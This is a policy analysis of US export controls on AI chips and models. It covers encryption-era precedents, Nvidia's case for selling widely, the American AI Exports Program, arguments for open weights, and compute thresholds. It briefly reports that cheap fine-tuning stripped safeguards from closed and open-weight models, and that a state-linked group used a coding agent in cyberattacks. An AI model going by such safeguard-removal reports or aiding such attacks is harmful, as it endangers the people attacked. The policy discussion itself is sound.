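President Reagan went further in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that the government should classify federally funded fundamental research if security requires controlling it. Officials therefore have to decide openly that a project is secret, so researchers know whether their work is restricted.

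BIS's regulations similarly exclude published information, as well as technology and software that come from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish.

Unpublished work inside companies mostly falls outside the exclusion for fundamental research. NSDD-189 expressly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI writing a paper on how models represent facts can probably rely on the exclusion if the company intends to publish the results. A training method that the company keeps as a trade secret is not covered, however basic the science. Much of what puts a frontier model ahead of its rivals is now kept secret in this way.

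This makes export control depend on whether a method is public rather than on how dangerous it is. A company can free a method from control by publishing it, even if it would be useful to a rival's army. Corson's conditions would come closer to measuring the risk, but many AI methods would fail the last one because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish advanced methods of their own.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers what scientists produce but not the equipment they need. A foreign university that plans to publish everything may still need a licence for an advanced chip. The American Action Forum warns that controls on models and cloud computing would force American universities to obtain more deemed export licences for foreign students. It notes that 83% of the doctorates international students earned in 2021 were in science and engineering. If lack of access to computing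 and models hinders AI research more than secrecy does, the exclusion does not address the larger problem.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States had a similar argument over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, the State Department regulated most strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter, while American customers could buy versions with 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

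People outside government could also break the weak encryption that the United States allowed companies to export. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, decrypted a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days, using idle time on other people's computers. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption, and software companies complained that foreign customers would buy it elsewhere. A 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

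In 1997, two House committees approved a bill to relax the controls on encryption, and two others amended it to do nearly the opposite. A National Research Council panel, most of whose members had received classified briefings, had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It pointed out that encryption also protects American companies and infrastructure from spies and criminals. The panel recommended relaxing the controls step by step but not abolishing them.

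Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician and former Berkeley graduate student, was suing for the right to publish the source code of an encryption program without a licence. He argued that source code is speech, so the licence requirement was unconstitutional censorship in advance. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed, two to one, but the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

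The court never reheard Bernstein's case, because the government changed the rules first. In January 2000, the Commerce Department let companies export retail encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a single technical review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the government. Several pressures had built up, so it's hard to say which was decisive. Foreign supply and commercial demand best explain the looser rules for retail products, and Bernstein's case probably had more to do with the source code rule.

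Exporters still needed licences for embargoed countries, some sales to foreign governments and certain specialised products, and many had to submit products for review or report their sales. Encryption still has its own export categories. A 2024 U.S. statute uses the mass-market category to define some of the products it can exempt from its controls on Iran.

The old export limits also harmed security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption, and that attackers could make modern browsers use it. Officials in the 1990s who considered only what foreign spies and criminals might hide with strong encryption would have missed this harm.

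Open-weight models resemble encryption software in that anyone can copy them and foreign developers offer their own. Advanced chips are different because they can't be copied like software and few factories can make them. Encryption is also mainly a defensive tool, while a frontier model might help someone attack a network or build a weapon. The encryption controls are therefore a good precedent for weighing security against commerce and science, but officials doing so today could decide on stricter controls for some AI systems.

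### Does weighing let industry dilute security?

Many supporters of strict controls fear that if officials weigh security against commerce and science, companies will talk them out of protecting the country. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described a long-standing division over export controls. One side argued that lost sales and jobs can themselves weaken security, and the other argued that security must come first.

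Companies have an advantage in such a debate. They know what a refused order would cost them and can pay lobbyists to explain it, while the security benefit of refusing is uncertain and often secret. They also have a reason to exaggerate what foreign competitors can supply. The Heritage Foundation's Cold War paper *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow* recommended that officials apply strict standards when judging whether products they considered releasing were available from foreign suppliers. The H20 chip shows why people still worry. Within four months, the government went from restricting it on security grounds to expecting a share of the revenue.

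The reply is that officials can often lower the cost to commerce without giving up security, by choosing the cheaper of two rules that offer the same protection. For example, BIS could have opened its exemption for American cloud companies to well-run local firms without obviously increasing the risk of diversion. Officials have to trade security for commerce only when no cheaper rule protects equally well.

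Refusing to weigh the harm to commerce and science would not stop lobbying. Lobbyists would argue about what counts as security, as they already do when they claim that exports preserve the American lead. If officials estimate the danger and the harm to commerce and science separately, it is easier to see when they have accepted a risk for the sake of sales. They can also require solid evidence of foreign supply. A competitor's chip should count as a substitute only if government engineers have tested it and its maker can deliver enough units.

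Someone outside the agency still has to check the estimates, and the export statute largely prevents judges from doing so. The 1996 encryption panel is a partial model. Most of its members had seen secret evidence, and the panel published its conclusions, but some members worked for technology companies. A similar panel on AI could exclude employees of the affected companies.

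## The view that selling widely is itself a security aim

Some people argue that a country is safer when the rest of the world runs AI on that country's chips and models. On this view, losing sales is itself dangerous, so an export ban can weaken the country that imposes it. People who weigh security against commerce instead treat lost sales as a commercial loss accepted for the sake of safety.

### Who makes the argument

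Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. He told CNN in July 2025 that he wanted "the American tech stack to be the global standard", as reported in The Nightly's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears*. The stack is the set of layers behind an AI product, from chips and data centres to models and applications. Huang says half of the world's AI developers are in China. According to Fortune (2025), he called it a mistake not to have researchers there build on American technology.

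Huang gave his fullest statement of this view in April 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He agreed that the United States should always have the best chips, first and in the greatest numbers. But he also wanted Nvidia to compete in China, and he called giving up that market "a disservice to our national security". He said that China contributes more open models than any other country, and that if its developers design them for chips from the Chinese company Huawei, the models will run best on Huawei's chips for buyers in Africa or the Middle East too.

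Some officials agree. According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". William Kimmitt, under secretary for international trade, said in the Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it "to allies around the world".

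Selling to allies is a very different policy from selling to China, and Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, supports only the first. She would keep the most powerful computing clusters in the United States and its closest allies, sell less powerful computing to partners, and deny China anything that could give it a meaningful military advantage. Sales to partners would leave less room for Chinese suppliers. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, argues for moving quickly because China is still building up its production and will have more to offer those markets later.

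### From a sale to security

The argument is that selling chips widely brings in revenue for research on the next generation. Foreign engineers also learn to program American chips and write software for them, which makes changing supplier expensive. Their dependence lets the American government set conditions, threaten to cut off supplies and learn more about what buyers are doing. If the government blocks a sale, the customer buys from a competitor and pays for that competitor's research instead. Huang said in May 2026 that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*.

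These are all claims about fact, so evidence could show any of them to be wrong.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Exports pay for extra research | Whether the seller could have sold the same chips at home |
| Users stay with the stack they know | What it costs developers to move a model to other chips |
| Dependence gives leverage | Cases where a buyer changed its conduct to keep its supply |
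| The seller can see how buyers use the technology | Logs, reports and inspection rights in the particular deal |
| A denied customer pays for a competitor | What customers bought after a refusal |

Whether these gains are worth the computing power that the buyer receives is a judgement, and it depends mostly on who the buyer is.

The claim about research is weak while chips are scarce. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues that until Nvidia can meet all the demand for its chips, every chip it makes for China is one it doesn't make for America. If so, exports add little to Nvidia's revenue. Huang says American laboratories get the first chance to buy, but that doesn't increase the number of chips. Exports of older chips compete less directly with American orders, though they may still take up factory capacity.

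As evidence that developers can switch chips, Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang replied that switching takes a lot of work. Both can be right, because a rich laboratory can pay engineers to adapt its models, while a small company or a ministry will probably use whatever works immediately. If so, lock-in is weakest for the large Chinese developers whose dependence would matter most to American security. Patel also observed that China built successful rivals to Tesla's cars and Apple's phones while both were on sale there. Huang answered that a driver can easily switch to another brand of car, but software written for one kind of processor is hard to move.

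A seller has the most leverage before a sale, when a buyer who wants chips may accept safeguards to get them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips this way to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". Spreading deliveries over several years also helps. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a plan that would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, so Washington could check each year how the Emirates had used the last shipment. The seller has less power after delivery because the chips keep working, whereas the provider of a hosted model can still monitor its customers and cut them off.

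Buyers also notice when a seller wants them to be dependent. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes chips and computing power as resources that can now be tied to political alignment. Allies have reason to worry too, since the June 2026 order cut off Anthropic's customers in London along with everyone else.

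### How easily the buyer can find a substitute

The most serious objection to selling to a rival is that computing power makes the rival stronger. Patel argued that any extra amount helps, because a model that can find flaws in software is much more dangerous if its owner can run a million copies than a thousand. Huang replied that China already has enough computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, and could make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, because it has plenty of energy and empty data centres.

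The disagreement is largely about how much of a refused chip order China could replace with its own chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese companies want 100,000 Nvidia chips and Chinese manufacturers could supply the equivalent of either 20% or 80% of them.

| Share China could replace | Net computing power the sale adds | Business the sale takes from Chinese manufacturers | Force of a threat to stop selling |
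|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80,000 chips | 20,000 chips | Strong |
| 80% | 20,000 chips | 80,000 chips | Weak |

If China can easily replace the chips, selling them adds little to its strength and takes a lot of business from Huawei, but a threat to stop selling wouldn't worry China. If China can't replace them, the threat is powerful, but each sale also helps China a great deal. Supporters therefore can't claim the full benefits of both leverage and weakening a competitor from the same sale.

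Patel raised a similar difficulty when he asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's if China would do the same things without them. Huang said that Chinese buyers take what they can get and prefer Nvidia mainly because its chips are easier to program. His answer is consistent, but easier programming also lets Chinese engineers build better models sooner.

A better reply is that the share changes over time. Refusing to sell today may give Chinese manufacturers the customers they need to replace everything later. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports that Huang thinks giving up the market speeds up China's push for self-sufficiency. How much it does depends on what China would have spent anyway. Egan puts the investment through one state chip fund at close to $100 billion, so Chinese chipmakers would not have lacked money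 even if Nvidia had stayed. But they also need customers who test their chips and write software for them, and a ban on Nvidia's chips helps provide those customers.

The case is much easier to make for sales to countries that are not rivals. A hospital in Brazil that buys American chips does not arm anyone, as long as the chips stay there and Chinese companies don't secretly rent them.

### The American AI Exports Program

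President Trump ordered the creation of a programme to promote such sales in July 2025, in Executive Order 14320. The Commerce Department launched it on 21 October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Companies form consortia that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Commerce Department's *AI Consortia* describes the help that chosen consortia receive:

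- American officials offer their packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" and speak to foreign governments on their behalf.
- BIS gives their export licence applications priority.
- They get priority access to federal financing.

IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* notes that the government is supposed to support deals that meet security requirements it has approved.

Much of the financing would come from the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that supports American exports. It is allowed to have up to $135 billion in loans outstanding and has used about $34 billion of that, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*. However, *America's AI Exports Program*, by the Washington think tank IFP, calls the programme's resources modest and nowhere near enough to support American companies in every market.

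Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026. On 16 November, the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). Selected consortia get government support but no contract. In a second phase, which takes applications from 30 November, companies can seek help with a single deal without offering the full package, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The Commerce Department (2026) also announced an agreement with Qatar in November to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

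The day before the department named the consortia, its Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on rented computing. Together the measures resemble Egan's plan, since one promotes sales to partners and the other is meant to stop Chinese companies from using what the partners buy.

The programme can improve security only if it produces sales that companies wouldn't have made without it. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) doubts that companies need the help, because their worldwide sales channels already seem to work well. Salesforce, whose package the department chose, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Consensus Drift, in *An AI Exports Program Without a Map*, expected consortia to drift towards easy markets and officials to drift towards deals that well-placed people wanted. CNAS (2025) recommended spending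 public money only on exports that matter to national security and that the market would not deliver.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, point out that the deals most in need of government support are also the most likely to fail as businesses. The countries where China is a serious competitor are also those that most want to keep buying from both China and the United States. They suggest supporting deals with serious customers in such countries, for uses that would be costly to move to another supplier.

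### Does "security alone" still exclude anything?

This view is right that if exports can make a country safer, even an official who cares only about security has to weigh the sales lost to restrictions.

The problem with this view is that almost any sale can count as a security gain. Soybean exports earn money, the government taxes it, and the taxes help pay for the army. By that reasoning, the share of H20 revenue that officials expected in 2025 was also a security measure. Advocates often mix economic and security aims, as in the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. When the Commerce Department invited proposals in April 2026, Kimmitt said in one sentence that the programme would support well-paid American jobs and help build the world's AI infrastructure on American technology and values.

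Officials can reasonably change their minds about a chip when they learn something new. But if they never have to show how a sale or a ban affects security, the words "security alone" can justify either. The words keep their meaning if officials may count a sale as a security gain only after answering questions such as these:

- Which military threat or serious attack does the sale make less likely or less harmful? "American leadership" is too vague an answer, but keeping a rival's equipment out of a port that the navy uses would be specific enough.
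- What would the buyer do otherwise? A written offer from a Chinese supplier is better evidence than a general fear of losing the market.
- How much computing power could reach a rival, including through resale and rental?
- Would officials be equally pleased if a company from an allied country won the contract? If a South Korean supplier would keep Huawei out just as well, any preference for an American one needs another explanation.

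Supporters could answer the last question by saying that only an American supplier gives Washington leverage. That might be true, but they should say what Washington would use the leverage for and why the buyer couldn't soon escape it.

By this test, the Qatar agreement would count as a security gain if officials could show that Qatar would otherwise have bought Chinese technology and that inspections would keep Chinese military users off the American chips. The revenue would not count, however large. The government could still approve the sale for commercial reasons, but it would have to say so.

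Commercial interests can also distort the evidence. Phenomenal World attributes the turn towards exports partly to technology companies seeking new markets, and Nvidia gains from the policy Huang recommends. Huang made a similar accusation when he told Patel that the controls sacrificed chipmakers "for the benefit of one company". Both sides have something to gain, so officials should get their estimates from people who sell neither chips nor models.

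Supporters of exports might object that this test is too demanding, because dependence develops over years while a ban affects shipments immediately. Officials could allow for that by making a prediction when they approve a deal, for instance that a country's ministries will still run on American systems in five years. If the ministries start buying from Huawei after two years, officials should stop counting similar deals as security gains. They could test restrictions the same way, by predicting how long a ban will delay a rival and later checking the prediction.

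## The view that open access serves science, defence and other states

Supporters of open access see foreign buyers' dependence on American technology as a danger, while supporters of wide sales see it as a gain. Supporters of open access also think that dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do, and that scientists and defenders need the models that governments hold back. Most accept security as an aim, but they doubt that restrictions achieve it or ask whose security the restrictions protect.

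### If dangerous abilities spread anyway

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to attack power grids or release biological weapons. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such AI from spreading.

Her argument depends on what a government is trying to control. Limiting who can build the most capable systems of the day is fairly practical, because those systems need enormous clusters of chips. But it gets harder every year to deny everyone a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling.

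Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft paper from the University of Surrey, cite an estimate that better training methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If a model costs *C* to train today, then *m* months from now an equally capable one will cost:

cost = *C* ÷ 2^(*m*/8)

By this formula, a developer could match a $100 million model for $12.5 million after two years and about $1.6 million after four, even if chips got no cheaper. Inspectors who started with a few large companies would end up watching universities and small firms. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and the authorities have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

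She recommends using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the point when anyone can get one. During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do, and can screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, and help power companies secure their systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same aim as reducing the harm expected from an ability that has spread to a given degree.

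Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They add that a defence based on restricting access to models is brittle, because one leak can undo it. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit every product built on that model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A defence close to the target doesn't depend on where the attacker got help. For example, a laboratory that makes DNA to order can refuse a dangerous sequence whether the customer designed it with AI or from a textbook.

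Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say an intervention needs stronger justification the more it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The order of June 2026, issued after they wrote this, fits the description well. It cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and it came by letter without public notice. Its defenders could answer that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated a real flaw, though nobody had yet shown any harm from it.

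Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments are bad at building resilience. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American record so far underwhelming. The Commerce Department can restrict a company with one letter, while securing thousands of hospitals and schools could take years. Existing defences may also be too weak, because governments built them when few people had the skill to attack.

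Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, fears that restrictions move dangerous activity out of sight. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), he argues that people who lose access to a supervised service turn to smuggled chips, offshore providers or copies on their own machines. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey shows that some people evade bans, but not how many obey them.

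Gomes adds that closed models are vulnerable too. Researchers removed safeguards from one of OpenAI's closed models for less than 20 cents by retraining it on ten harmful examples through the company's own service. OpenAI can screen or close that service, but nobody can stop people from retraining weights they have already downloaded.

Gomes would let weights circulate widely and instead have chips keep a tamper-proof record of large training runs. Older chips without this feature would remain in use for years, and a record of large runs would miss the retraining that removes safeguards, because it takes little compute. He concedes that the benefits and risks of open weights are inseparable.

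### What scientists and defenders need

To test whether a model is safe, independent evaluators need deeper access than ordinary customers get. Louise Marie Hurel of RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that this need grows as models become more sophisticated. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. Hurel adds that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

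Open weights solve part of this problem. A university group can examine the weights directly and repeat an experiment years later, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it mid-study. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers can do the safety research that requires deep access.

Government restrictions are only part of the reason outside scientists cannot study the weights of models such as Fable 5. Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights to itself before and after the June order, so commercial secrecy would have prevented scientists from studying them even without the order. The argument for open access is stronger against a ban on publishing weights, because such a ban would take away models that scientists could otherwise have.

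In July 2026, after reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta issued a joint statement in favour of open weights. As Woodward and Rogoyski report, the companies argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and warned that outsiders can't inspect the closed models that many people would depend on. OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for the opposite position the same week. Both sides had commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones.

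AI can help defenders. In July 2025, Google's agent Big Sleep found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite, and its developers fixed the flaw before attackers could exploit it. Google says only attackers had known about it. But Google used its own system, so the example shows that defenders need capable AI, not that everyone must have it.

Kapoor and Narayanan give a better example of open access. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. This advantage depends on someone having time to fix the flaws. A large software company has staff who can do this, but a small hospital with an old computer system may not.

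### Foreign researchers inside American laboratories

A restriction based on nationality can also exclude the people who build the models. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (1 July 2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They add that foreign-born people make up as much as 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories. They give no year for MacroPolo's count and no source for the 70% figure.

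They conclude that a bar on foreign nationals prevents most engineers at American laboratories from using their employers' best models. This overstates the effect, because many people who trained or were born abroad are now American citizens or permanent residents, whom the export regulations do not count as foreign. The share of staff without either status must be smaller than 70%, but losing even a fifth of a research team could stop its work.

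Restricting access can also weaken security. If the engineer who best understood a safeguard was Canadian, the order would have kept her from repairing it. The government seems to have recognised this, since on 26 June it let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. A rule based on each employee's role and a background check would have done less harm than one based on nationality, and would also have covered an American employee who might steal the weights.

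Such a bar could also discourage researchers from coming. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The index came out in April, before the order, so the fall must have other causes, probably including tighter immigration rules.

### Access that a foreign government can withdraw

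Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national defence against cyberattacks. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind these models, so nearly every other country has to rent or download what it uses. Even when access is restricted, hostile groups can use open-weight models or register accounts under false names. A country that loses its access could therefore face attackers with nearly the best AI while its own defenders use weaker models.

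They describe this danger as growing rather than immediate, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as old software and weak passwords. The June order did little direct economic damage in Europe. The Dutch news outlet IO+ points out in *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) that the models had only just appeared and that probably no European company had built its whole business on them. The order mattered more because it showed that allies could lose access overnight.

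RUSI's commentary objects that the June order and the American pre-release reviews, whose criteria are classified, shut out every other country. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in a published law.

The European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, he took the order as a further reason to strengthen Europe's control over the technology it relies on. European researchers disagreed about how to do that. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint investment modelled on Airbus, the European aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable 5 and should secure access to them through contracts, investment in data centres and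 credible trade threats.

Many of the steps that commentators connect with the order had begun before it:

- In the EU, the Commission had proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act earlier in June. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) gives its aim as keeping important AI from depending on the discretion of foreign states.
- In Britain, companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for what they called a fully sovereign frontier model. The government had started investing through its Sovereign AI Unit in April.
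- In Latin America, Chile's president had announced the regional model Latam-GPT in February. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model two days after the order.
- In Asia, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free from the risk of export controls. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The Chinese company Z.ai released a new open model the day after the order, and Graylin and Rosenwasser also count this as a response to it. Z.ai almost certainly trained the model before the order, but it may have timed or advertised the release to take advantage of the news, in which case the order still helped a competitor's marketing.

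Full independence is out of reach for almost all these countries. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while one cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to secure enough AI for essential work in other ways:

- Organisations should use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model in reserve.
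- Governments should store the reserve model's weights at home, with enough chips to run them. They put the cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Allies should negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies before the next restriction.
- Governments should keep paying for basic cyber security, which probably buys more protection per pound than training a model.

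A reserve of open-weight models is useful only with enough machines to run them. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run it. China could also stop publishing such models, and the United States could restrict their use by its own companies and allies.

GPS is a precedent for allies losing trust in a supplier and building their own alternative. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system despite decades of alliance with Washington. China also built one, and Russia revived its old one. Together, the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

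### China's objection

Chinese officials make the broader complaint that the chip controls are a blockade of their country's development. When the controls came out in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its supremacy in technology.

Sullivan's stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible gives this complaint some support, as does the ban's coverage of every buyer in China. A Chinese hospital that can't buy a chip loses the same medical benefit whatever the American motive. But "blockade" fits the later rules less well, because the United States allowed limited sales of the H200 and some of the shortage has been China's own choice. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese government discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, to steer demand towards Chinese chips.

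### Delay, vetted access and the claims of allies

Supporters of restrictions can accept that dangerous abilities will spread and still want to slow that spread. Suppose hospitals need 18 months to protect themselves against a new kind of attack, but anyone can download a model capable of it after 6 months. The hospitals would be exposed for 12 months, or for only 3 if developers delayed open release by another 9.

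Toner supports keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear, but objects to permanent restrictions. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that limiting access may help in the short run. But unless someone uses the delay to secure hospitals, it only postpones the attacks on them.

The formula for falling costs gives a rough estimate of how long a restriction can delay developers. Aschenbrenner estimated that chip controls make computing three times as expensive for Chinese developers. If they spent no more than before, they would need about 13 months of improvements in training methods to make up for the higher price. That could be long enough to repair many computer systems, but hardly to settle a long rivalry.

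Defenders may not need open release. A developer can give a capable model to vetted security teams, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, and monitor how they use it. Hosting a model also makes misuse easier to detect. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The attack shows that closed models can be misused, but Anthropic caught it because the model ran on its service. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have seen their requests. This evidence comes from Anthropic alone, and nobody has independently verified how successful the attacks were.

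Vetted access does not reach every defender. The American list of June 2026 left out every foreign hospital and power company, and small American organisations may lack the staff to apply or to use the model well. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that developers keep access open to allied countries' cyber security agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cyber incident response teams, even when a government restricts general access. That would address much of the defenders' complaint without publishing the model's weights.

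Allies also have no general right to every American capability. A British power company can need to find the weaknesses in its own network without needing a tool that can break into everyone else's. The United States could give it supervised access or tell it which flaws to repair. Allies have a stronger claim to fair procedure, especially since the American exports programme encourages them to build on American technology. The United States should at least tell them when it might cut them off and how they could appeal. In an emergency, it could warn allied governments privately to avoid alerting attackers.

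## Can dangerous uses be separated from ordinary ones?

A rule that let a power company search its own network for weaknesses, but never anyone else's, would satisfy almost everybody in this debate. The four views disagree about whether anyone can write such a rule. If officials can identify the dangerous uses of a chip or a model, they can restrict only those and leave commerce and science alone. Otherwise, every restriction also stops some ordinary work, and someone has to decide how much of it to give up.

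### Two measures of a dual-use technology

In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to explain why rival countries agree to limit some weapons but not others. According to CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), a notice for a talk at Stanford, they judged technologies on two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

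Battleships are easy to tell apart from cargo ships, which don't carry heavy guns and armour. It is hard to tell whether uranium enrichment is military or civilian, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But few industries enrich uranium, so governments can let inspectors in without exposing much else. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies and found that agreements failed for almost every one that was widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish. They call this combination a "dead zone", and the Stanford notice puts large general-purpose AI models in it.

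Their theory is about agreements between rivals, and a government doesn't need a rival's consent to restrict its own companies. But the two measures are still useful here. Officials don't know which buyers to refuse when harmful and harmless uses look the same, and their mistakes affect many people when the technology is widely used.

An advanced chip looks the same in a hospital's data centre as in an army's, although a large cluster of chips is hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places such clusters between missile silos, which satellites can count, and biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Inspectors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training itself to find out what a cluster was doing, but this information would also reveal the laboratory's methods and perhaps the country's military programmes.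 Hardware that proves how it was used without revealing anything else might help, but Daley says that whether it would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

Model weights are even harder to separate by use, because they are only a file, and anyone who holds them can quickly retrain the model for another purpose. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra, reports that her team found it trivial and cheap to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Unpublished weights are like enriched uranium in one helpful way, though, because few people outside the developer need a copy.

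The developer of a hosted model can read each request, which makes dangerous uses easier to tell from ordinary ones, but an enormous number of people depend on the service. CNAS (2023) compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and points out that civilians do most AI development.

### Thresholds of size or performance

A threshold on computing power or chip performance covers the largest projects, and officials can apply it before anyone does harm. Daley defends it as a temporary measure. A frontier training run needs so many chips and so much power that it leaves evidence before the model is finished. But he warns that reasoning models can gain abilities by computing for longer on each answer, without a new training run that would cross the threshold.

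Small systems built for one dangerous task fall below compute thresholds. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise the belief that a model's danger rises with the computing power used to train it. They report that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These run on Nvidia Jetson computers, which are about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. By that ratio, a Jetson has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,130, while BIS's 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips begin at 1,600. They also describe a Chinese dataset for training a model to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

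These cases prove less than they first seem to. A compute threshold can't stop a drone from recognising a tank, but people who defend thresholds mostly fear what only very capable general-purpose models can do, such as finding flaws in thousands of programs. Gupta and Reddie argue that computing power is an unstable substitute for defining and testing the danger, not that it is irrelevant.

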